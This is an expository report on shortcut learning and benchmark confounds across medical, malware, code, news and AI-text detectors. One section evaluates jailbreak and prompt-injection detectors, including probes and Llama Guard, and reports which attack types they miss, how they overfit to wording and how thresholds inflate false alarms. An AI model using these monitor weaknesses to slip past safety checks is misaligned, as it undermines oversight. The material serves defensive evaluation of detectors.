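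Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, created a similar situation with real images. They selected chest X-rays so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, so most of the men had fluid around the lungs and most of the women did not. For retinal scans, they added a faint image filter that matched the diagnosis equally often, and for handwritten digits they used the thickness of the line. They then tested the networks on balanced data, where the mark and the label were uncorrelated, and on inverted data, where the correlation was reversed. They also trained comparison networks on rebalanced data, repeating the rare combinations of mark and label until the correlation weakened. The figures are AUCs.

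| Task and mark | Ordinary training: balanced test | Ordinary training: inverted test | Rebalanced training: balanced test | Rebalanced training: inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, line thickness | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Retinal scans, filter | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The networks used some information about the disease, because otherwise they would have scored 0.5 on the balanced data. But the X-ray network relied on sex so heavily that it did slightly worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. Rebalancing raised its score to 0.84, so the images already contained enough information about the disease. The design may exaggerate the effect, because each network also had to predict the mark itself, which probably made the mark easier to use.

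The strength of the correlation also mattered. On the digits, the countermeasures that Müller and Berens tried brought no substantial gain when the mark matched the label 85% of the time or less. When it matched 98% of the time, the best of them improved AUC on the inverted data by 25 to 30 points out of 100.

### Android malware from different app markets

A correlation between an app's source and its label can arise without anyone intending it. Arp and colleagues looked at AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, the official store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps from the whole collection will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious ones mostly from Chinese markets.

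To measure the effect, the team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, and the other added 1,000 from Google Play. The team trained and tested a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

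| Detector | Malware from | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese markets | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| DREBIN | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| OPSEQS | Chinese markets | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

DREBIN missed 3.6% of the malware in the first dataset and 15.4% in the second. Accuracy hardly changed, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, even though it relates to where developers publish their apps rather than what the apps do.

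Malware on Google Play might be harder to detect because it has to get past the store's own checks, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Arp and colleagues took both the harmless and the malicious apps from a single market. DREBIN's recall was then 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina, below the 0.846 for Google Play, so Chinese malware was easy to detect only when the harmless apps came from somewhere else.

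The team trained a separate classifier on each dataset, so the drop from 0.964 to 0.846 is not a transfer gap. The drop could well have been larger if the team had run the first classifier on the Google Play malware.

### Buffer sizes and word counts in vulnerable code

Arp and colleagues found less obvious marks in a dataset of 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labeled "vulnerable". The vulnerabilities involved buffers, which are fixed-size blocks of memory. Some buffer sizes appeared almost only in safe snippets. A size of 32 occurred 116 times, 115 of them in safe code, and 1,024 occurred 100 times, 96 in safe code. Neither size makes a program safe, and both probably reflect the habits of whoever wrote the examples.

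These sizes alone cannot explain a high score, because they are rare and VulDeePecker, the neural network the team examined, receives placeholders such as INT1 instead of the numbers. A comparison with a simpler model is better evidence. The team trained a linear classifier on short runs of up to three symbols, without telling it where they occurred in the snippet. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while the network caught 81.8%. The network had 18 times as many parameters and could in principle follow the order of the code, but a high score on this dataset required neither. VulDeePecker also cuts off every snippet after 50 symbols, which can remove the line that decides whether a buffer overflows.

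*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) raised the same doubt about three newer datasets. Two security researchers reviewed 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each. Only 151 of the 300 contained the vulnerability, and the researchers could not confirm any of those 151 from the function alone. Each depended on something outside the function, such as the values that other parts of the program pass in. Yet papers had reported high scores for models that receive only the function.

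The researchers then trained a simple classifier using only how many times each word occurs. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column gives the F1 of a classifier that labels every function vulnerable, which depends only on the share of functions that are vulnerable.

| Dataset | Functions with the label "vulnerable" | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from always answering "vulnerable" |
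|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is striking, but the Devign result is less so, because a program that always gives the same answer would get a higher F1 than word counts did. Accuracy is more informative for Devign. Word counts reached 63%, compared with 52% for always answering "safe" and 68% for the best published model. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless.

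*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* goes a little too far in calling spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the good published results. Word counts can contain some real evidence, because long functions, or functions that copy memory, may be riskier in any project. But it is hard to see how that evidence could produce an F1 of 0.96 when experts cannot decide a single case without more context.

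### News articles and their publishers

In the Reuters collection, each article has a subject field. Real articles have one of two subjects and fake articles one of six others, so a classifier that received only this field reached an F1 of 1.000. Verma then tried to clean the data by discarding the field, deleting the agency's name and removing duplicate articles. The F1 of a classifier that used the text fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered it only to 0.926.

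The remaining marks are part of the articles' overall style. The word "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, were among the strongest signs of a real article. Words such as "video", "featured" and "getty" (from picture credits) indicated a fake one. These words reflect how an agency and a website prepare their pages, and a filter cannot remove them all without removing the article.

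Verma next trained and tested the models on different topics. The training set contained Reuters politics articles and three of the fake subjects, and the test set contained Reuters world news and the other three. The best linear model's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Most of this drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the test set, which was 12%, compared with 46% before. At equal proportions, F1 was 0.943.

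DistilBERT, a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text, started higher and fell much further, from 0.999 to 0.259, or to 0.689 at equal proportions. It labelled about 77% of the real articles as fake, although they came from the same agency as the real articles in its training data, so it had learned something narrower than "Reuters style". Its score of 0.9995 on validation data from the training topics did not reveal the problem. Neither did a split by date, on which both models lost almost nothing because the publishers kept their styles over the period.

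When Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 fact-checked political statements, their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, which is close to chance. But the test changed the kind of text as well as its source, since the statements average 18 words and the training articles about 415. A fairer test would use full articles from other publishers.

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of that kind. In its data, every article has the reliability rating of the website that published it, so a model can get the label right just by recognising the website. RoBERTa, another pre-trained network, scored 96.9% on a random split and an average of 80.4% when the test articles came from websites outside the training data. Guessing would give 50%. Scores on the unseen websites ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on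 which websites were in the test set. The network did better on websites that resembled training websites with the same rating.

They also shuffled the ratings among the websites, so that the labels were unrelated to reliability. RoBERTa still scored 95.0% on a random split, which it could only do by recognising which website an article came from. This proves that the network can solve the benchmark this way, but not that it does so when the labels are real. The loss of 16.5 points on new websites suggests that it did to a considerable extent.

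A dataset with more publishers makes this harder. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves. They trained a classifier several times, holding out a different kind of article for testing each time. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

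| Articles kept for the test | Score on held-out articles like the training data | Score on the articles kept for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Testing on a new event did not change the score, even for the pandemic, with all its new vocabulary. New publishers lowered the score by about 0.1, and removing one political side from training lowered it far more. Cutting the training data to the most prolific publisher in each reliability category widened the gap for new publishers from 0.1 to 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. With only one publisher per category, training can't separate a publisher's style from its label, however many of its articles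 are added. A developer with a limited budget should therefore add publishers before articles.

### Cheap checks for shortcuts

A metadata-only baseline is a classifier that receives an item's metadata, such as its subject field, date or file size, but not its content. If it scores well, the benchmark labels can be predicted without doing the task, and the score of any model that receives those fields is hard to interpret. A low score is weaker evidence that the labels can't be predicted this way, because the content may also contain marks of its source. For example, a metadata-only baseline could not have exposed the picture credits in Verma's fake articles.

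A related check leaves out the part of the input that the task depends on. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, where a language model has to choose between a true answer and a common falsehood. A linear classifier was given six simple measurements of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words, but not the question. It was right 68.9% of the time. On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, the same method had an AUC of 0.973, largely because invented answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. HaluBench has the same flaw because 10,000 of its examples were copied from HaluEval QA. On BoolQ and PIQA, the AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance level.

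Simple baselines on the full input, like the word counts for vulnerable code, show how much of a score requires a complicated model, but they do not show that the easy signal is illegitimate. Arp and colleagues compared a neural detector of network attacks with a rule that only counted the packets of data in each ten-second window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and the neural detector caught 88.2%. A surge in traffic is a reasonable sign of an attack, but this recorded attack was too conspicuous to show whether the neural detector was worth using. When a simple baseline fails, the result shows only that the features it used are not enough.

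Developers can also train a classifier to predict the source of each item, from its content or from a language model's internal activations. If the classifier succeeds, the items carry marks of their source, which only matter if the sources also differ in their labels. A model may still use a shortcut even if the classifier fails. When Verhoeven and colleagues tried to predict the publisher, their classifier reached a correlation coefficient of only 0.18, and they concluded that recognising publishers could not fully explain its success at detecting misinformation. But a model that cannot tell two tabloids apart may still recognise both as tabloids, which is enough for a shortcut if most tabloids in the data have the same label. The study's classifier also kept most of its pre-trained parameters fixed, and one that could adapt more freely might have identified more publishers.

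A developer can run these checks in minutes or hours to learn whether to distrust the score on a random split, but none of them estimates the score in deployment. Measuring the drop in score requires data in which the mark and the label are no longer correlated.

### When a mark is a legitimate signal

Whether a mark is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. Arp and colleagues note that the same correlation can be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another. In the worked example, a classifier that follows the mark is right whenever the mark matches the label. If the mark still matches 90% of the time in deployment, the classifier is more accurate than one that follows the task feature, which is right 80% of the time, and removing the mark would make it worse. If the mark matches less than 80% of the time, following the task feature is more accurate.

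The negative words in TruthfulQA are a borderline case. Many of its questions concern popular misconceptions, for which the true answer is often a denial. Counting negations is a sensible strategy for those questions, but it is little evidence that a language model can recognise truth in general, which is how people tend to read the score. Similarly, a platform can block articles from websites it has already rated by using the website's identity directly. It needs a learned model for the websites it has not rated, where memorised ratings don't help.

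A mark's reliability also depends on who controls it. Patients have no reason to alter the traces a scanner leaves in an image, so a hospital that keeps its scanner may be able to rely on those traces for years. But a malware developer can add the Play Store's address to an app in a minute, and people who run a fake news website can copy the opening line of an agency report.

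## How do safety detectors perform on datasets they were not trained on?

Companies that offer language models often run a detector on incoming prompts to flag jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules, and requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building a weapon. The detector may also look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page for a model to read. Developers usually train these detectors on a mix of malicious and ordinary datasets. A prompt's source can then reveal its label, as it did for the Android apps and the news articles.

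### Linear probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one such list, h. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Probes are popular because they use activations the model computes anyway, whereas running a second language model of similar size could double the compute needed to answer a prompt (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. The team improved them by scoring each prompt on its most suspicious tokens instead of an average over all tokens,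 so that a long text could not dilute a short harmful passage. This fix depended on knowing how the new prompts would differ from the training prompts.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on prompts from sources they were not trained on. The study combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful help (AdvBench and HarmBench), attempts to extract a secret password (Mosscap), and emails with hidden instructions (LLMail). The harmless prompts include real company emails from Enron and everyday questions from Dolly. The main probe used 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message.

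In five-fold cross-validation on all the datasets together, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. On the official test splits that come with six of the datasets, its AUC was 0.997. Fomin then merged two password datasets that shared the same instructions and ran a leave-one-source-out test, training 17 probes on 16 datasets each and testing each probe on the dataset it had not seen. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912. The share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranked a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%.

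Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models. Across all four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B. The gaps for the three added models may be slightly too small because Fomin chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on left-out datasets.

The way the overall AUC is calculated could exaggerate the gap. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUC can't be computed for each of them separately. The overall AUC therefore compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe gives higher scores to all prompts, the AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy on single datasets avoids this problem, but it depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 here.

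| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy when left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little. The deepset test split has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points. The large differences would matter in practice. On Enron, the share of ordinary emails that the probe flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

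Neither the type of attack nor the size of the model predicts well how many attacks a probe will detect in a dataset left out of its training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, but the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none. A probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B detected 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer it used.

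Detectors that read the text itself also vary in how well they catch different types of prompts. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with the probe's threshold set so that both flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, and the probe caught 63.9%. When the instructions were hidden in documents, Llama Guard caught 27.4% and the probe 60.4%.

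Even a left-out dataset may resemble the training data. AdvBench stays in the training data when HarmBench is the test set, and vice versa. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two fell by 26.5 points, to 44.6%. Leaving out whole categories lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points on average, so most datasets depended less on having a similar dataset in training. Exact duplicates across datasets also made up 10.5% of the benchmark, and all were harmless examples. Removing them would probably widen the gap between in-distribution and left-out accuracy.

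### How much the dataset's name reveals

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features derived from them, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy is unsurprising, because an Enron email and an attempt to extract a password differ in subject as well as formatting.

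In this benchmark, knowing which dataset a prompt came from is nearly enough to tell whether it is malicious. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. The published sizes and shares imply that a program given only the dataset's name could choose the more common label and be right about 90% of the time. If it scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset, its AUC would be about 0.974, which makes a cross-validated AUC of 0.996 much less impressive. Like the source mark in the earlier toy example, the name wouldn't help on a new dataset.

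But recognising which dataset a prompt came from can't explain the whole gap. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising that dataset doesn't help predict the label, yet the probe lost the most accuracy there. The average gap over five datasets containing both malicious and harmless prompts was 12.5 points. The probe must have learned differences between the two kinds of prompt in those datasets that didn't hold elsewhere. Some of these may be differences in wording. Others may reflect different ideas of what counts as malicious, which would be a concept shift. If the only malicious prompts in a probe's training data are requests for dangerous information, it is unlikely to classify a request for a password as an attack.

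### Coefficient retention

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts. This separate network rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which 47 are active on average for each token.

Using these sparse features in place of the raw activations lowered a probe's AUC on left-out datasets from 0.912 to 0.838 and its accuracy from 81.8% to 74.5%. One dataset of hidden instructions, BIPIA, accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 points of lost accuracy. On Gemma-3-27B, the sparse features were more accurate than the raw activations, at 76.2% against 68.3%. The advantage of sparse features is that people can examine them one by one.

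Suppose that feature j has a coefficient w_j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) in a probe trained without dataset i. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i)/w_j.

In a hypothetical example, a feature might have a coefficient of 2.0 in the full probe and about 1.9 in most of the probes trained with one dataset left out, but only 0.06 when that dataset is jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, because retention uses only the worst case. Negative retention means that leaving out some dataset reversed the feature's effect.

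Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 met this definition on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, 14% of the features were shortcuts with a cut-off of 0.3, 28% with 0.5 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have made them look useful.

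Low retention shows that a feature's coefficient depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be relevant to the task. Mosscap accounted for six of the flagged features, more than any other dataset, and it is also the main source of password attacks. Without Mosscap, a feature that recognises requests for a password would lose its coefficient, even if it worked perfectly on new password attacks. A feature that recognises the fixed instructions at the start of every Mosscap prompt would also lose its coefficient, but it would only identify the dataset.

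### Removing shortcuts and trying other remedies

If the flagged features caused the gap, deleting them should improve performance on left-out datasets. Fomin deleted them from the sparse-feature probe for Llama, and the mean AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that other features compensated for the deleted ones and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

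That restraint is justified, but the experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts in general. Thousands of features remained, and many could contain the same cues. Verma's fake-news classifier likewise kept most of its score after its 1,000 most heavily weighted words were removed.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including deleting the flagged features on Gemma. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on left-out datasets.

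| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training a network to hide the dataset's identity from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, by the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
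| Deleting the 22 flagged sparse features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

The second remedy removes the directions that identify datasets. A direction here is a weighted combination of activations, and removing it deletes the information it carries. Removing these directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify datasets therefore also carry information about harm. This overlap is expected when each dataset specialises in one kind of attack, because what makes the prompts malicious also makes the dataset recognisable. More varied data could separate the two kinds of information, but a correction applied to the same data may not be able to.

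In a later experiment, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe then read the model's activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to choose between two undefined classes, "A" and "B", worked about as well. The method adds little computation, but David and Fomin do not claim that it closes the gap between performance on the training datasets and on new ones.

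### Evidence that some probes follow wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mainly learn surface patterns. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but detected between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts.

The team then had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. Both versions were harmless and differed only in phrasing, which is direct evidence that these probes relied on phrasing.

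Probes may not all rely on the dataset source to the same extent. When a probe is trained on only two datasets, one for each label, the source predicts the label perfectly. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench, while the probes trained on two datasets caught at most 43.4% of AdvBench. The studies used different models and settings, but the comparison fits the fake-news finding that adding sources helps.

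### Thresholds and false alarms

As in the capsule study, a detector with a good AUC can raise too many false alarms on new data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four language models and set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset. They then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, and detection on twelve families of jailbreaks. Finally, they reset the thresholds using other ToxicChat prompts, again aiming for 5%.

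| Language model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The old thresholds produced two to four times as many false alarms as intended. Setting a new local threshold helped the COVID-19 models recover missed patients. For the safety detectors, it controls the false alarms but lowers the detection rate by 20 to 36 points.

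A 5% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector that caught 70.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of harmless prompts would raise about 71 false alarms for each attack it caught. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the Llama-2 probe detected 36.3% of jailbreaks, although its mean AUC was 0.950. For one family of attacks, the Mistral probe had an AUC of 0.968 but caught none at that limit. Nearly all harmless prompts scored below those attacks, but the few that scored higher pushed the threshold above all of the attacks.

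### Detectors of AI-written code

Teachers, employers and publishers may want to know whether a person or a language model wrote a program. Contest sites are a convenient source of training data because a developer can collect human solutions to a problem and give the same problem to a language model. *MultiAIGCD* (Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen, 2025) uses 800 problems from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions. The human code dates from 2021 or earlier, before AI assistants became common, so its labels are fairly reliable.

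The dataset in *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test how well detectors transfer from contest code to other code. It contains over a million samples of general software, contest solutions and research code, including output from 43 language models. The team trained the same neural network on each kind of code separately and then on all three together. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the human and AI labels and weighted by how common each label is.

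| Trained on | General software | Contest solutions | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest solutions | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

A detector trained on contest code lost almost 49 points on general software. Training on all three kinds of code restored the score, but it also made every column an in-distribution test, so the bottom row can't show how the detector would do on a fourth kind.

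Testing on a new programming language usually lowered scores less. A detector trained on Python scored 98.9 on Python and between 80.3 and 88.8 on five other languages or language groups. One trained on C and C++ scored 97.0 on Java, which has similar syntax, and 67.3 on Go.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) extends this dataset to two million samples from 77 language models and changes both the programming language and the type of code between training and testing. It trains its detectors only on contest solutions in Python, Java and C++. The table gives macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for human and AI code), averaged over the detectors.

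| | Contest solutions | General and research code |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java and C++ | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| New languages | 0.42 | 0.21 |

When the type of code was new to the detectors, a new programming language made no further difference. An analysis of individual predictions suggests this was because the neural detectors gave too much weight to features of contest code, such as the standard opening lines of a C++ solution. They also often labeled human code as AI-written because it had explanatory comments, which are rare in contest solutions but common in research code.

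The scores near 0.20 also reflect a change in the balance of labels. Six simple classifiers scored exactly 0.18 on the whole test, which is what a detector would get by giving every program a label that only 22% of them have. Always choosing the other label would score 0.44. The errors suggest that the rarer label is "AI", because all the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human programs, but there was no AI program that they all missed. The main failure was therefore labeling human programs as AI, and a different threshold might have prevented part of it. The best trained detector, a linear classifier based on word sequences, scored 0.43, so it may have done little more than label most programs "human". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model with no training on this benchmark, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the data when asked to reason before answering.

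Detectors that separate AI code from human code handled new language models better than new kinds of code. Demirok and colleagues found no significant loss in performance when the test code came from a model missing from training, but a substantial loss on new programming languages. Identifying which family of models wrote a program is much harder. In *AICD Bench*, the average macro-F1 for this task was 0.149 for models seen in training and 0.046 for new ones, slightly below the 0.057 for guessing. These tests used models from roughly the same period, so they are weak evidence of how detectors would perform on code from much later models.

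Teams in the SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition faced a similar problem, with training data that was all contest code and 91% Python. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned CodeBERT's F1 for AI code fell from 0.99 on the training data to 0.35 on new languages and domains. Only 22% of the programs it flagged were AI-written. Other systems did far better with the same kind of training data. In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) reached an F1 of 0.79 by fine-tuning a language model lightly, with a single pass over the data and equal weight for each programming language.

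In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) report a macro-F1 of 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on the test set. They replaced names and numbers in the code with placeholders, hid random tokens and inserted pieces of ordinary text, then trained the network to give consistent answers across these versions. They made these changes after an earlier model had failed on the test set, and they knew that a third of the test items mixed code with text, so the test score may overstate how well the model would do on another new source. The validation data would have given them little guidance, because removing the consistency training lowered the validation score by only half a point.

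## When must all of an author's work stay on one side of the split?

Leaving out a whole dataset, as in the tests of safety detectors, requires several datasets, but scores can also be overstated for a reason found within a single dataset. Many datasets contain several items by the same person, and a random split usually puts some of them in training and others in the test. A model can then get a test item right by recognising whose it is. An author-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all of a person's items on the same side. Whether developers should use one depends on whose work the model will process in deployment.

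### How recognising an author passes for doing the task

Suppose a forum has 100 authors with 50 posts each, and a model has to tell which posts come from people with an anxiety disorder. Half of the authors have one, and all of an author's posts carry the same label. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the posts contain no trace of anxiety, only personal style, and that a model can identify a known author by style 90% of the time.

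With a random split, practically every author has posts in the training data. The model recognises the author of 90% of the test posts and repeats that author's label, which is always right. For the other 10% it picks the wrong author, but about half of those wrong authors happen to have the right label. Accuracy is therefore

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The model learns nothing about anxiety under either split. When the split is author-disjoint, it has never seen the test authors, so it can't predict their labels from their style, and its expected accuracy is 50%.

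More generally, if style identifies a known author with probability a, a random split gives an accuracy of (1 + a)/2. A model that recognises the author of only half the posts would score 75%.

A model can sometimes recognise a person from a single measurement. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A model trained on nine recordings of each person can diagnose the tenth perfectly, because each person walks at a different speed. It is right about half the time for people who weren't in the training data, because speed hardly separates the two groups.

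### Random and person-disjoint splits in health data

To measure the effect on real data, Saeb and colleagues used smartphone recordings of 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. The dataset has 10,299 records, each summarising 2.56 seconds of movement. They trained random forests to recognise the activity and compared random splits with splits that kept all of each person's records on one side.

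With a random split, the error rate was about 2%, however many people the data included. When no one's data appeared in both the training and test sets, the error rate was 27% for a model trained on one person and tested on another, 9% for a model trained on 15 people, and about 7% for one trained on 29.

Everyone in this dataset performed all six activities, so a recording's label can't be inferred from who made it. But the random split still gave the model examples of how each test person walks and climbs stairs, so it never faced an unfamiliar gait. Consecutive records of the same walk are probably also very similar. Having the same author on both sides of the split can therefore inflate a score even when that author's labels vary.

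Saeb and colleagues then simulated patients and healthy people, which let them compare both estimates with the true error on ten new people. They adjusted how much people differed from one another and how much each person's records varied. The person-disjoint estimate stayed close to the true error, while the random split greatly underestimated it. The underestimate shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

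In the team's review of studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phone or wearable sensor data, almost half used random splits. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review of research on mental health around childbirth, describes two studies that randomly split pooled observations, one that kept each participant's data on one side of the split, and one that did not report its method.

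### An objection from two reviewers

Two reviewers of the 2017 paper published their comments alongside it. In the resulting exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), Little, Varoquaux and colleagues disagree about whether keeping all of a person's data on one side of the split is the right remedy.

Little argues that keeping all of a person's records on one side of the split can break cross-validation's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. In one clinical dataset, the values of a feature differed significantly between each person and the rest, so removing a person from training produces a test set unlike the training set. Successive records from one person had an average correlation of only 0.06. If records are independent draws from a fixed collection of people, a random split is valid and a person-disjoint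 split isn't.

The argument is correct for a fixed collection of people, but a diagnostic model will be used on new patients. They will also differ from everyone in the training data, so the test should include that mismatch. And the low correlation doesn't show that a model can't identify people. It measures whether one record predicts the next once the person's average is known, and the average itself may identify the person.

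Some of Little's other objections are stronger. Removing people from the training data can remove patterns that the final model would have learned, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. The estimate also varies a lot when there are few people. And a person-disjoint split does not remove other confounds. If every healthy participant is younger than every patient, a model can diagnose by age and still do well on new participants.

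Varoquaux agrees that a different split can measure a confound but not fix it, and describes a brain-scan study that dealt with one directly. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement affects the images, so a model could estimate age from movement. The researchers tested their model on a subset of scans in which age and movement were uncorrelated.

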